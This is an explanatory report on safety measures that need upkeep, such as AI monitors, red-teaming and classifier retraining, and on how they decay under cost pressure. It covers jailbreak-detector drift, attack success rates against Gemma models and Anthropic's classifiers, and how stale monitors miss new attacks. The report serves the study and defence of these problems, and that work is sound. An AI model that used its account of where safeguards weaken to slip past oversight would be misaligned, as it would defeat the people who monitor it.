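# Safety measures that need continual upkeep, and how they decay under cost pressure

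## What separates a one-time safety measure from one that needs upkeep?

Organisations that run risky technology spend money on two kinds of safety measure. They build or install some once, such as a braking system or a physical barrier. Others depend on people continuing to judge difficult cases, look for new weaknesses or update software. Self-driving car companies, social media platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) developers rely on both kinds, and all of them come under pressure to spend less.

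A camera inside a test car is a one-time safety measure, while having a supervisor review its footage needs upkeep. The company buys the camera once and can run it for years at almost no cost, but it must pay the supervisor every month. If it stops paying the supervisor, the camera still records, but nobody notices a driver who is looking at a phone. Uber had such cameras in its self-driving test cars in 2018, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found this after one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

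A one-time measure is a safeguard whose cost falls mostly at the start and which then works with little further spending. A recurring measure protects only while it receives upkeep, such as staff time, computing power or fresh data. Safeguards can be classified by when the cost falls and by what happens to the protection if spending stops. These criteria usually agree, but when they conflict, the second matters more. Suppose a company pays testers once, before a launch. The faults they found stay fixed, but their search for new ones ends with the contract. Against attackers who keep searching, testing is therefore a recurring measure, and the company has paid for only the first round.

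CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, workplace safety guidance from the US public health agency, makes a similar distinction. It ranks engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, above work rules and protective equipment, mainly because engineering controls work without much human action. Work rules and protective equipment "require significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". Engineering controls can cost more upfront, but they tend to cost less to operate over the long run. Protective equipment can look cheap but become expensive when many workers need it every day.

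"One-time" describes how money is spent on a safeguard and doesn't guarantee that the safeguard will last. Even an installed safeguard needs occasional attention, and CDC advises regular evaluation of every kind of control. Someone can also switch a safeguard off. Uber disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking in its Volvo test cars whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection.

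The gap between the two kinds widens when an attacker keeps improving. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, present a theoretical model of a contest between an attacker and a defender who both use increasingly capable AI. If the defender removes a dangerous function altogether, the protection holds however skilled the attacker becomes. For example, an attacker can't use an AI system to move money if the system has no means of moving it. A partial barrier needs rebuilding, but only at the rate at which the attacker's capability grows. Detection needs more upkeep because the defender has to re-establish it against the attacker's whole capability. If that capability rises from 100 to 110, upkeep of the barrier depends on the increase of 10, while upkeep of detection depends on the full 110. The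 paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves fitting the model to real data as an open problem, so it gives a reason to expect detection to need more upkeep but doesn't show how much more.

### Four measures that need upkeep

Most of the recurring spending in these industries goes to human review, red-teaming, retraining and monitoring. Each follows its own schedule and becomes more expensive for a different reason.

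A human review queue is a line of cases waiting for a person to judge them. Users send some cases by reporting posts, and software sends others. A driverless car that meets a blocked road can also send one, to ask a remote human assistant for guidance. The company has to pay for staff time around the clock, and it needs more as the number of users or vehicles grows. Often the staff must also respond quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such requirement for the monitoring of the company's research. After a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like that requires people on call even in a week with no alerts.

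Red-teaming means having people or software look for ways a system can fail or be misused, so that the company can fix them. Companies buy it in rounds, typically one for each new model or new version of a safeguard, so the cost grows with the number of releases. Results from one version carry over poorly to the next. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the filters that the AI company Anthropic uses against requests for help with weapons, and they red-teamed each new design, for more than 1,700 hours in total.

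Those filters are classifiers, models that sort content or conversations into allowed and disallowed. Retraining one takes new labelled examples, engineers' time and some computing power. It is needed whenever attackers find a new trick or the company changes its rules, so the resources required can grow even if the number of users doesn't. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. A security team discovered the new attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. Each new threat took 40 to 90 hours to handle. The team could handle three or four a month, while new attack variants appeared daily.

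Monitoring is the most continuous of the four. An AI monitor is an automated system that reads an AI model's activity and flags what looks harmful. The company has to buy computing power for every hour the model works, so the cost grows with use. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It has since extended this kind of monitoring to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". People must also review each flag that software cannot settle, so a company that expands monitoring without hiring reviewers moves the shortage from monitoring to human review.

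### Most safeguards are mixtures

Few safeguards are purely one-time or purely a matter of upkeep. A classifier, for example, costs money to build, run and retrain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers typically start by gathering thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content by hand. The finished classifier is fast and cheap to operate, but any change of policy means training it again.

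Suppose a company's chatbot handles one billion requests in its first year and two billion in its second. Screening costs $0.0004 per request. Each round of retraining costs $50,000, and the company needs six rounds in the first year and eight in the second.

| Part of the cost | Year 1 | Year 2 | What it grows with | If the company stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $600,000 | $0 | Kinds of content covered | The finished classifier remains |
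| Running | $400,000 | $800,000 | Requests from users | Screening ends at once |
| Retraining | $300,000 | $400,000 | New attacks and rule changes | Screening continues but misses more new attacks |
| Total | $1,300,000 | $1,200,000 | | |

Building the classifier accounts for about a quarter of its cost over two years, so a manager who thinks of it as already paid for overlooks the other three quarters. As the last column shows, if the company stops paying to run the classifier, the loss is immediate and obvious. If it stops retraining, the classifier handles requests the next day just as it did the day before, so the saving appears to do no harm.

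In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute says AI developers should list the safeguards that stop people getting harmful behaviour out of a system, the safeguards that keep dangerous users away from it, and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. The institute also recommends a plan for regular reassessment, because protection that is sufficient at launch may not remain so.

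Companies can also shift spending between retraining and running a classifier. OpenAI offers a classifier that reads a written policy each time it judges a piece of content. A company can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining, but each judgement takes more computing power. In the invented budget, spending on retraining would fall and spending on running the classifier would rise. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. It limits the computing power the newer kind uses by having small classifiers choose which content it examines.

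### Four ways protection weakens

Any loss of protection over time counts here as erosion, and it can come about in four ways.

- Decay is a fall in protection because the world changed while the measure and its budget stayed the same. In a test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an existing classifier blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of requests in three styles of attack that were missing from its training.
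- Cutback is a deliberate reduction in the staff, time or computing power given to a measure: a platform with 200 reviewers dismisses 50 of them.
- Dilution spreads the same resources over more work. Ten reviewers who had two minutes for each case have one minute after the number of cases doubles.
- Poor substitution replaces a costly measure with a cheaper one that protects less. A platform might swap reviewers who read whole conversations for a filter that searches for banned words, and then miss every threat that avoids those words.

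Only cutback requires a decision to do less. Decay needs no decision, and dilution can follow from a decision about something else, such as opening a service in a new country. Cost pressure here means anything that makes safety spending harder to justify, including thin margins, investors' demands, rapid growth or a race with rivals. It can therefore weaken a safety measure even if nobody decides to cut it. A fast-growing company, for example, may keep its whole review team and still give each case half the attention it once did.

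Substitution is the hardest to judge from outside, since a cheaper measure may protect just as well as the old one, or better.

### Why spending does not show protection

Anthropic's classifiers came to protect better while costing less to run, so a lower computing bill doesn't by itself mean that a safeguard has been weakened. Cunningham and colleagues' final system used less than a fortieth of the computing power of their starting design, which reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the final system at a lower rate than in any other version they tested, and none of them found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. It also interfered less with ordinary users, flagging 0.05% of normal traffic, where an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. The savings came from a first check that needs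 very little computing power because it reuses calculations the AI model has already made, and from passing only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more.

Automation can also reduce the work of upkeep. Sangfor automated most of its classifier's retraining, and Ming and colleagues report that handling a new threat now takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort. In two months the automated process handled 14 of 15 new threats unaided, or about seven a month, roughly double the old pace. People still confirm that a threat is real and take over when the process fails, so the classifier needs much less upkeep than before but is not a one-time measure.

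The total in the invented budget can be misleading. In the second year, the company could cut it from $1,200,000 to $600,000 by finding a screening method that protects equally well and costs $0.0001 per request, or to $800,000 by cancelling retraining. Cancelling retraining would save less money, yet only that cut would weaken protection. Increases can mislead too. Running costs doubled between the two years only because the number of requests doubled, and no request was checked more carefully than before.

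Protection needs its own measurements. For a classifier, these might include the share of harmful requests it catches, the share of harmless ones it blocks, and the effort an attacker needs to get past it. For a review queue, they should include the time before someone acts. There is no settled standard, and the AI Security Institute treats the choice of measures, and of the thresholds for good enough performance, as an open question.

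One number is rarely enough to show whether a safety measure has weakened. An intermediate version of Anthropic's system cost 5.4 times less to run than the starting design, and both had about 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that testers needed less time, on average, to find each weakness in the cheaper version. Experts working outside the main testing programme later broke it with universal methods, though this took them substantial effort and automated tools. The rates are based on only two weaknesses in one version and five in the other. It is hard to say whether the saving weakened the system, but a company that had tracked only the rate would probably have decided that it hadn't.

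Measurement of this kind is itself a recurring cost, because it takes new red-teaming, newly labelled cases and people to check a sample of decisions. A company under cost pressure can cut those as well, and the damage may then go unnoticed for some time. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of shortcuts in the engineering of AI systems and warns that the resulting problems can lie dormant until performance drops or the system fails.

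## Why does protection fall when the safety budget stays the same?

A fixed budget buys roughly the same amount of safety work each year, but the work needed rarely stays the same. Users ask about new things, attackers learn, the company replaces its AI model, and the number of cases grows. As a result, the safety measures decay, the work is diluted across more cases, or both. Much of the best evidence comes from researchers who deliberately left a system unchanged and recorded what happened.

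### How a classifier falls behind

A classifier is trained on examples collected up to a certain date. Requests keep changing after that date while the classifier stays the same, so a growing share of them resemble nothing in its training data. Engineers call this distribution drift. Some of the drift comes from ordinary users, whose requests also change over time. The rest comes from attackers, who drop the methods that a classifier blocks and share the ones that still work.

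Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured the effect for chatbots. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A version retrained every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the unchanged one caught 95.8%. Both were set to flag one harmless request in a thousand.

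The retraining also cost little, because each week the detector labelled the new requests itself. Piet and colleagues found that this worked as well as having people label every one, but only with enough human labelling at the start. When the first round of human labelling covered only a week, a detector retrained monthly on its own labels caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, about the same as one that was never retrained (95.5%), while one retrained on human labels caught 99.8%. These figures probably understate the problem, because the study assumed attackers who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who could test requests against it would presumably reduce its catch rate faster.

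Computer security has dealt with adapting attackers for much longer. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of data and tested it on the months that followed. Malware families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the malware in a month. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of this unfamiliar malware, compared with 97% to 99% of the familiar families. In the last two months, a detector retrained monthly caught 99.5% of all malware, while the unchanged one caught 96.2%.

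Protection can fall even without an attacker when a platform changes its own rules. When it adds a rule, its classifier has not been trained on examples of what the rule forbids. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that, on one test set, two safety classifiers caught violations of a newly added rule about 12 percentage points less often than violations of rules they were trained on.

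A company that watches only one overall score can easily miss the early signs. The malware detector's score for telling good files from bad stayed almost perfect throughout, but its false alarm rate, which the researchers had set at 0.1% of harmless files, reached 0.62% in one month. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a similar problem in the moderation of online comments, where harm related to people's identity shifted enough to trigger its own alarm while the measure of overall drift stayed below its alarm level. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital AI systems that nobody altered after launch. Their predicted risks stopped matching what happened to patients, often before their ability to rank patients by risk had visibly changed. The decline was more closely tied to changes in how and when staff recorded data than to changes in the patients.

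### How often to refresh

A simple model shows what a company gives up by refreshing a safeguard less often. Call its effectiveness just after a refresh E₀, and suppose it then loses a constant proportion of what remains, at rate d. After time t without upkeep, effectiveness is

E(t) = E₀ × exp(−dt)

and the average over a refresh interval of length T is

E₀ × (1 − exp(−dT)) / (dT).

If effectiveness halves every six months, d is 1.386 per year. With quarterly refreshes, dT is 0.3466 and average effectiveness is (1 − 0.7071) / 0.3466, or about 85% of the fresh level. The table includes other intervals and assumes that each round of retraining costs $50,000, as in the earlier invented budget.

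| Refresh | Cost per year | Average effectiveness | Effectiveness just before the next refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $600,000 | 94% | 89% |
| Quarterly | $200,000 | 85% | 71% |
| Half-yearly | $100,000 | 72% | 50% |
| Yearly | $50,000 | 54% | 25% |

Moving from quarterly to yearly refreshes cuts the cost by three quarters and lowers average effectiveness from 85% to 54%. Moving from monthly to quarterly saves far more money ($400,000) but lowers the average by only about 10 points. The average depends on the interval between refreshes relative to the half-life. If effectiveness took two years to halve, yearly refreshes would also average 85%.

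The six-month half-life is an assumption, and measured rates of decay vary widely. The unchanged jailbreak detector's catch rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5% in nine months. At a constant rate, that implies a half-life of more than nine years, so a detector refreshed yearly would catch about 96% of jailbreaks on average. But over those nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed grew 27-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%, and misses are usually the better measure for a safeguard against serious harm. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* lost between a third and five sixths of its catch rate as soon as the style of attack changed.

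*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares ten retraining schedules for a model that predicts how many beds a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, will need each day. The model isn't a safety classifier, but the study tests retraining intervals directly, using the same records of 409,307 emergency visits for every schedule. Over five simulated years, the average daily error was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 3.7 with quarterly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. Monthly retraining used a quarter of the computing power of weekly retraining, and the difference in error was too small to distinguish from chance. A hospital would therefore save money by moving from weekly to monthly retraining with almost no loss of accuracy, but moving from monthly to yearly would add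 1.4 beds to the average daily error.

The same study's results depart from the smooth curve. The patients changed only modestly until Covid-19 spread widely in Western Australia in January 2022. After that, the unchanged system became much less accurate, and by 2024 its error averaged 10.6 beds. Half-yearly retraining also did slightly better than quarterly retraining over the five years, which suggests that the timing of retraining matters as well as its frequency.

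A new attack can cause a much sharper drop. Piet and colleagues tested their regularly retrained detector on two types of computer-generated attack that were absent from its training data. Of the attacks that drew harmful answers from a chatbot, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. Retraining on any schedule can't help until someone notices the attack and collects examples. A second detector, which monitored the chatbot's behavior instead of the request's wording, caught 51% and 79%. It needed no retraining, but it missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks.

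The formula also errs in the other direction, because it falls towards zero, whereas a neglected classifier normally still catches the old attacks. It seems most useful for scheduling routine upkeep against slow drift. A company would still need staff and money in reserve for when something new appears. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for their hospital, with retraining at least monthly and again whenever the error crosses a set limit.

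### Postponed upkeep as a debt

Savings of this sort create what software engineers call technical debt, the future cost of a shortcut taken today. Tukur and colleagues apply the idea to safety and security. They sort 31 kinds of debt in AI systems into seven groups, ranging from data and model code to documentation and testing, and link them to six safety hazards and twelve security weaknesses. These debts are hard to trace partly because AI systems contain feedback loops, in which a system's output affects its later behaviour.

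In the invented budget, a company saves $150,000 by retraining its classifier once a year instead of four times. Retraining at the end of the year may bring the classifier fully up to date, but it doesn't undo the harm from requests that got through in the meantime. The company keeps the savings, while other people suffer much of that harm.

A classifier's errors can also compound if it labels its own training data, because each attack it misses enters the next round as an example of harmless content. Piet and colleagues avoided this by retraining weekly on all the data. To save computing power, they also tried retraining on only the half that the detector was least sure about. Over about nine months of weekly retraining, this version caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly less than the 98.0% caught without any retraining.

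### Tests go out of date

A company that keeps testing may still miss this decline, because tests need upkeep too and an outdated one tends to overstate protection.

Once researchers publish a set of harmful prompts, those prompts can end up in developers' training data, and a high score on them may then reflect memorisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The classifier with the best overall score fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while another lost only 6.5 percentage points. Leakage may not be the whole explanation, because many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests as business or research, which makes them harder to recognise. *GuardNet* (2026) reports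 a detector that had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen before. Here too, the kind of request may have differed between the tests.

Tests also become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models and found that in 29 of them the leading models' scores were so close that the test could barely distinguish the models. This had happened to 43% of tests less than two years old and 55% of those over five years old, although the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests had secret questions. Most of the tests measure ability rather than safety, but the same problem applies to safety tests, since a test that every version of a model passes can't show which version is weaker.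 Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular new questions and a rule, set in advance, for when to retire a test.

A new model version causes a different problem, because the old test results are for a model the company no longer sells. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used software to search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks succeeded 12% to 34% of the time on the generation where the software had found them, but 1% to 8% of the time on the others. Attacks found on Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while a fresh search on Gemma 4 reached 12.3%. A tester who only replayed the old attacks would therefore have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about five.

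Newer versions weren't reliably safer either. Attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 (33.7%) than on Gemma 2 (19.0%). Mitra ran each search only three times and used an AI model to judge the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Gemma 3 did worse in every run.

Old prompts can still be useful, though. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts, written by professional red-teamers, to two generations of four model families and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers. The prompts succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models than on their predecessors, and somewhat less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Part of the increase may come from the newer GPT and Claude models refusing fewer requests outright. Attacks that software has tuned to one model seem to stop working quickly, while prompts that people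 wrote for general use can keep working. It makes sense to rerun the old prompts on each new version, which is cheap, and to pay for a fresh search as well.

### More cases for the same reviewers

Dilution is simpler than decay, but it can be hard to spot because the shortage may be in one role while the total headcount looks adequate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example from ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%. The average number of submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. It is unknown whether the chairs' decisions became worse.

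Decay can cause dilution by creating more work for the same staff. When the malware detector's false alarms rose from 0.1% to 0.62% of harmless files, a company scanning a million such files a month would have gone from 1,000 false alarms to 6,200, even if its business hadn't grown. Its analysts could work faster and miss more malware, let the queue grow, or raise the threshold for an alarm, which would also let more malware through.

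### When reviewers lose practice

Organisations usually rely on human reviewers to deal with a classifier's failures, but the reviewers' skill also needs upkeep. Gan and Gan model how automation can weaken that skill. In their model, an organisation has people who look for errors and an automated checker that helps them. The people's skill fades unless they practise or train, and both cost money.

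The model measures how well someone tells errors from acceptable work by a standard quantity, d′. It compares the share of errors a person catches with the share of acceptable work they wrongly reject. The evidence from different sources adds up in the square of d′:

d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker

where 0.25 stands for what an untrained person can see. Each further unit of evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Take a team with a skill of 2.46 that wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable work. With a weak checker, worth 2.25, one more unit of skill raises the share of errors caught from 72% to 79%. With a strong checker, worth 16, the same unit raises it from 99.6% to 99.7%. Training costs as much as before and brings almost nothing, for as long as the checker works.

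An organisation that weighs costs against expected harm will keep up less practice as its checker improves. Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations, each bearing the full cost of its errors.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
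| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with assumed numbers, and they don't imply that automation is a mistake. Averaged over good times and bad, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. But the strong-checker organisation's losses are concentrated in the first few periods after a failure, when people might be relying on its reviewers most.

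The organisations in the model choose to spend less on practice. A company with an unchanged review budget could reduce practice too, without meaning to. The same reviewers work the same hours, but they now spend them confirming what the checker found and rarely search for errors unaided. If the checker then breaks down, or fails on a new kind of case without anyone noticing, the team may catch fewer errors than it did before it had the checker.

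Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. The closest case is colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight possible ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and after the introduction and wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

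A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. This is evidence against a large and rapid loss of skill, at least after using AI for this long. But the group was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. Neither study tested anything like the work of reviewing AI systems or online content, so it is harder to say how quickly those reviewers would lose their skill.

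If skill fades, a plan to retrain people after a failure comes too late for the first cases. Gan and Gan calculate how much spare skill a team would need to cover the delay. Suppose a task needs a skill level of 1, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above, it must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. In general, the team must start at the required level divided by r^(d − 1), where r is the share of skill kept each period and d is the delay in periods. With a delay of eight periods, it would need to start at about 2.09.

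The reserve can be smaller if trained help is already on its way, or if the work can safely wait. Reviewers can also be more suspicious for a while. In the simulation, this raises the share of errors caught by the strong-checker organisation at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, but it also quadruples the share of acceptable work wrongly rejected, from 5% to 20%.

Some industries require practice for this reason. To keep an active licence, operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Gan and Gan propose similar minimums for people who check automated work, based on how many errors they can still find unaided, because hours alone don't measure this ability. Practice hours can also go unrecorded. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand, but three years later government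 auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

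## Why are recurring safety costs cut when money is tight, and how often does it happen?

When money is tight, a company's managers may cut its safety budget, and recurring measures are the easiest place to find savings because the company can't recover money it has already spent. Suppose a self-driving car company has bought $2 million of braking hardware and pays $2 million a year to people who supervise its test drives. If investors want $1 million in savings this year, removing the brakes would save almost nothing, while dismissing half the supervisors would save the full amount. Uber saved on wages in this way when it went from two operators in each test car to one.

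Sales and production also have running costs, but their returns are easier to see. A manager who dismisses sales staff will probably see orders fall within months, while one who cuts safety training may see no change for years. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, argue that safety spending is especially vulnerable because it pays off slowly, and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to measure the benefit or justify the spending to investors. Most companies don't track what they spend on safety. The oil driller Patterson-UTI, which did make an estimate, put its spending on training and safety improvements at $150 million between 2001 and 2010, about a third of its overheads.

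Careers also depend on visible results. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a remark by an engineer at a car company. In more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, they found that most rewarded people more for last-minute rescues than for the training and upkeep that would have made the rescues unnecessary. One project leader said he had been promoted for such rescues. Over time, such a company fills its senior posts with people who are good in emergencies, and they tend to promote others like themselves.

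### A cut that loses money and looks like a success

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 million. It cuts inspections, which saves $1.5 million a year but raises the chance to 3%. The average yearly cost of accidents rises from $1 million to $3 million, so the company is $0.5 million a year worse off on average, even after the savings. But in the 97% of years without an accident, its accounts show a gain of $1.5 million.

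| Years since the cut | Chance of no accident without the cut | Chance of no accident with the cut | Savings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | $1.5 million |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | $7.5 million |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | $15 million |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | $30 million |

A manager who makes the cut and leaves after five years has an 86% chance of saving $7.5 million without an accident.

The quiet years also teach the manager very little. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the cut was harmless (leaving the chance at 1%) or harmful (raising it to 3%). After five years without an accident, the probability that it was harmful is

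0.859 / (0.859 + 0.951) = 47%

where 0.859 and 0.951 are the chances of five quiet years in the two cases. Five years of good results should have moved her from 50% to 47%. If she takes them as proof that the inspections were unnecessary, she is making a mistake that nothing in her own experience will correct. An accident wouldn't settle the matter either, because one in three of the accidents that follow such a cut would have happened anyway.

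The cut can make financial sense for a company that doesn't bear the full cost of an accident. It saves $1.5 million a year and adds two percentage points to the yearly risk of a $100 million accident, so the company gains whenever its own share of the loss would be below $75 million ($1.5 million / 0.02). A company that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million expects to lose only $1 million a year from the extra risk, so it comes out $0.5 million a year ahead. Victims, creditors and insurers bear the other $1 million a year in expected losses, which is more than the company gains.

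### Drift towards the boundary

Few companies cut recurring safety costs in one large step. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes how many small changes can have the same effect. He pictures work as bounded by three limits: the point where the company fails economically, the point where the workload becomes more than people will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

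People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They keep the variations that save money or effort. Each one becomes normal practice and the starting point for the next, so an organisation can become much less safe without anyone choosing that.

Layers of protection make the movement harder to notice. If a plant has several safeguards against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect because the others still hold. The danger of one person's shortcut therefore depends on the shortcuts other people have taken, often in departments that person never sees. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The people responsible for passenger numbers, cargo, schedules, docking and the ship's design had each made decisions that were reasonable or cheap from their own position,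 but together these decisions meant that one ordinary human slip could cause a disaster.

Suppose the company in the accident example makes another cut of the same size after each year without an accident, so that its yearly chance of an accident goes from 3% to 5%, 7%, 9% and then 11%. By the fifth year, it is saving $7.5 million a year, but its expected accident costs have risen by $10 million a year. Its yearly risk is then eleven times what it was before the first cut, yet the chance of getting through all five years without an accident is still 69%.

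Rasmussen's evidence comes from investigations of disasters. He writes that court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl show organisations migrating towards an accident under pressure to be cost-effective, rather than a coincidence of independent errors. These cases make drift believable, but they can't establish how common it is, because nobody investigates companies that stayed safe under the same pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift he described in a computer model, which shows that the forces he named are enough to produce it, but not how often they do.

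His account also gives a reason to think that one-time measures can lose their effect. When designers add a safety margin, people often adapt to it and use it up. For example, people who have radar or anti-lock brakes may go faster. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while someone keeps up the pressure, so they are a recurring cost too.

### The capability trap

While Rasmussen was concerned with accidents, Repenning and Sterman describe a trap in which cutting upkeep eventually damages ordinary output as well. In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it. Moving hours from maintenance to production raises output at once, while capability declines only slowly, so managers get what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period".

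An invented example shows how long the period can last. A team has 100 hours a week. It spends 80 of them on cases, handling ten an hour, or 800 a week, and 20 on upkeep such as updating its tools and written guidance. To clear a backlog, its manager moves all 100 hours to cases, and output rises to 1,000 a week. Without upkeep, the team becomes 2% slower each month, but its output stays above the old level for about eleven months. Over two years it handles almost exactly as many cases as it would have without the change, but by the end it handles only 616 a week. A manager with a backlog will find it very hard to restore the 20 hours of upkeep then, because output would fall further, to 493 a week, before it could recover.

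Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. Repenning and Sterman describe a boss who thinks the staff are lazy and demands the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week. The staff make up two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The boss sees six hours' worth of extra output, overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three, and applies more pressure the next time output falls.

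Cutting planned maintenance seems to have backfired at the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the best companies in its industry, while its plants ran 10% to 15% less. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of decline to cost-cutting that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Broken machines had to be repaired, so managers saved money by cutting planned maintenance, training and equipment upgrades. Breakdowns increased, and mechanics left planned maintenance to deal with them, which led to more breakdowns.

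Du Pont's attempt to restore planned maintenance suggests that cutting it had not really saved money. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had moved back towards planned maintenance by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which had also cut costs in the 1980s, started a similar programme. Its maintenance spending rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures later increased from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. The plants were not chosen at random, and the Lima figures come from people who worked on the programme, so other factors may explain some of the improvement. Despite the results at Du Pont, companywide cost-cutting then reduced the programme's staff and limited its growth. One member of the team had expected the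 company to take people away as soon as the problems subsided.

Factories eventually notice poor maintenance because it stops production. But when a neglected classifier misses more harmful requests, nothing at the company stops working and outsiders suffer most of the harm, so the grace period before the company feels the consequences could last indefinitely.

### Do accidents and injuries rise when money is short?

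Economists have tested the link between companies' finances and safety in several industries. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied airline accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplace injuries at companies with different levels of debt. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, studied injuries at companies trying to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. All three studies measured accidents or injuries because there is almost no data on safety spending.

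| Study | Sample | Financial condition | Difference in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 35 US airlines, 1957–1986 | Operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher the year before | 7.4% fewer accidents per flight |
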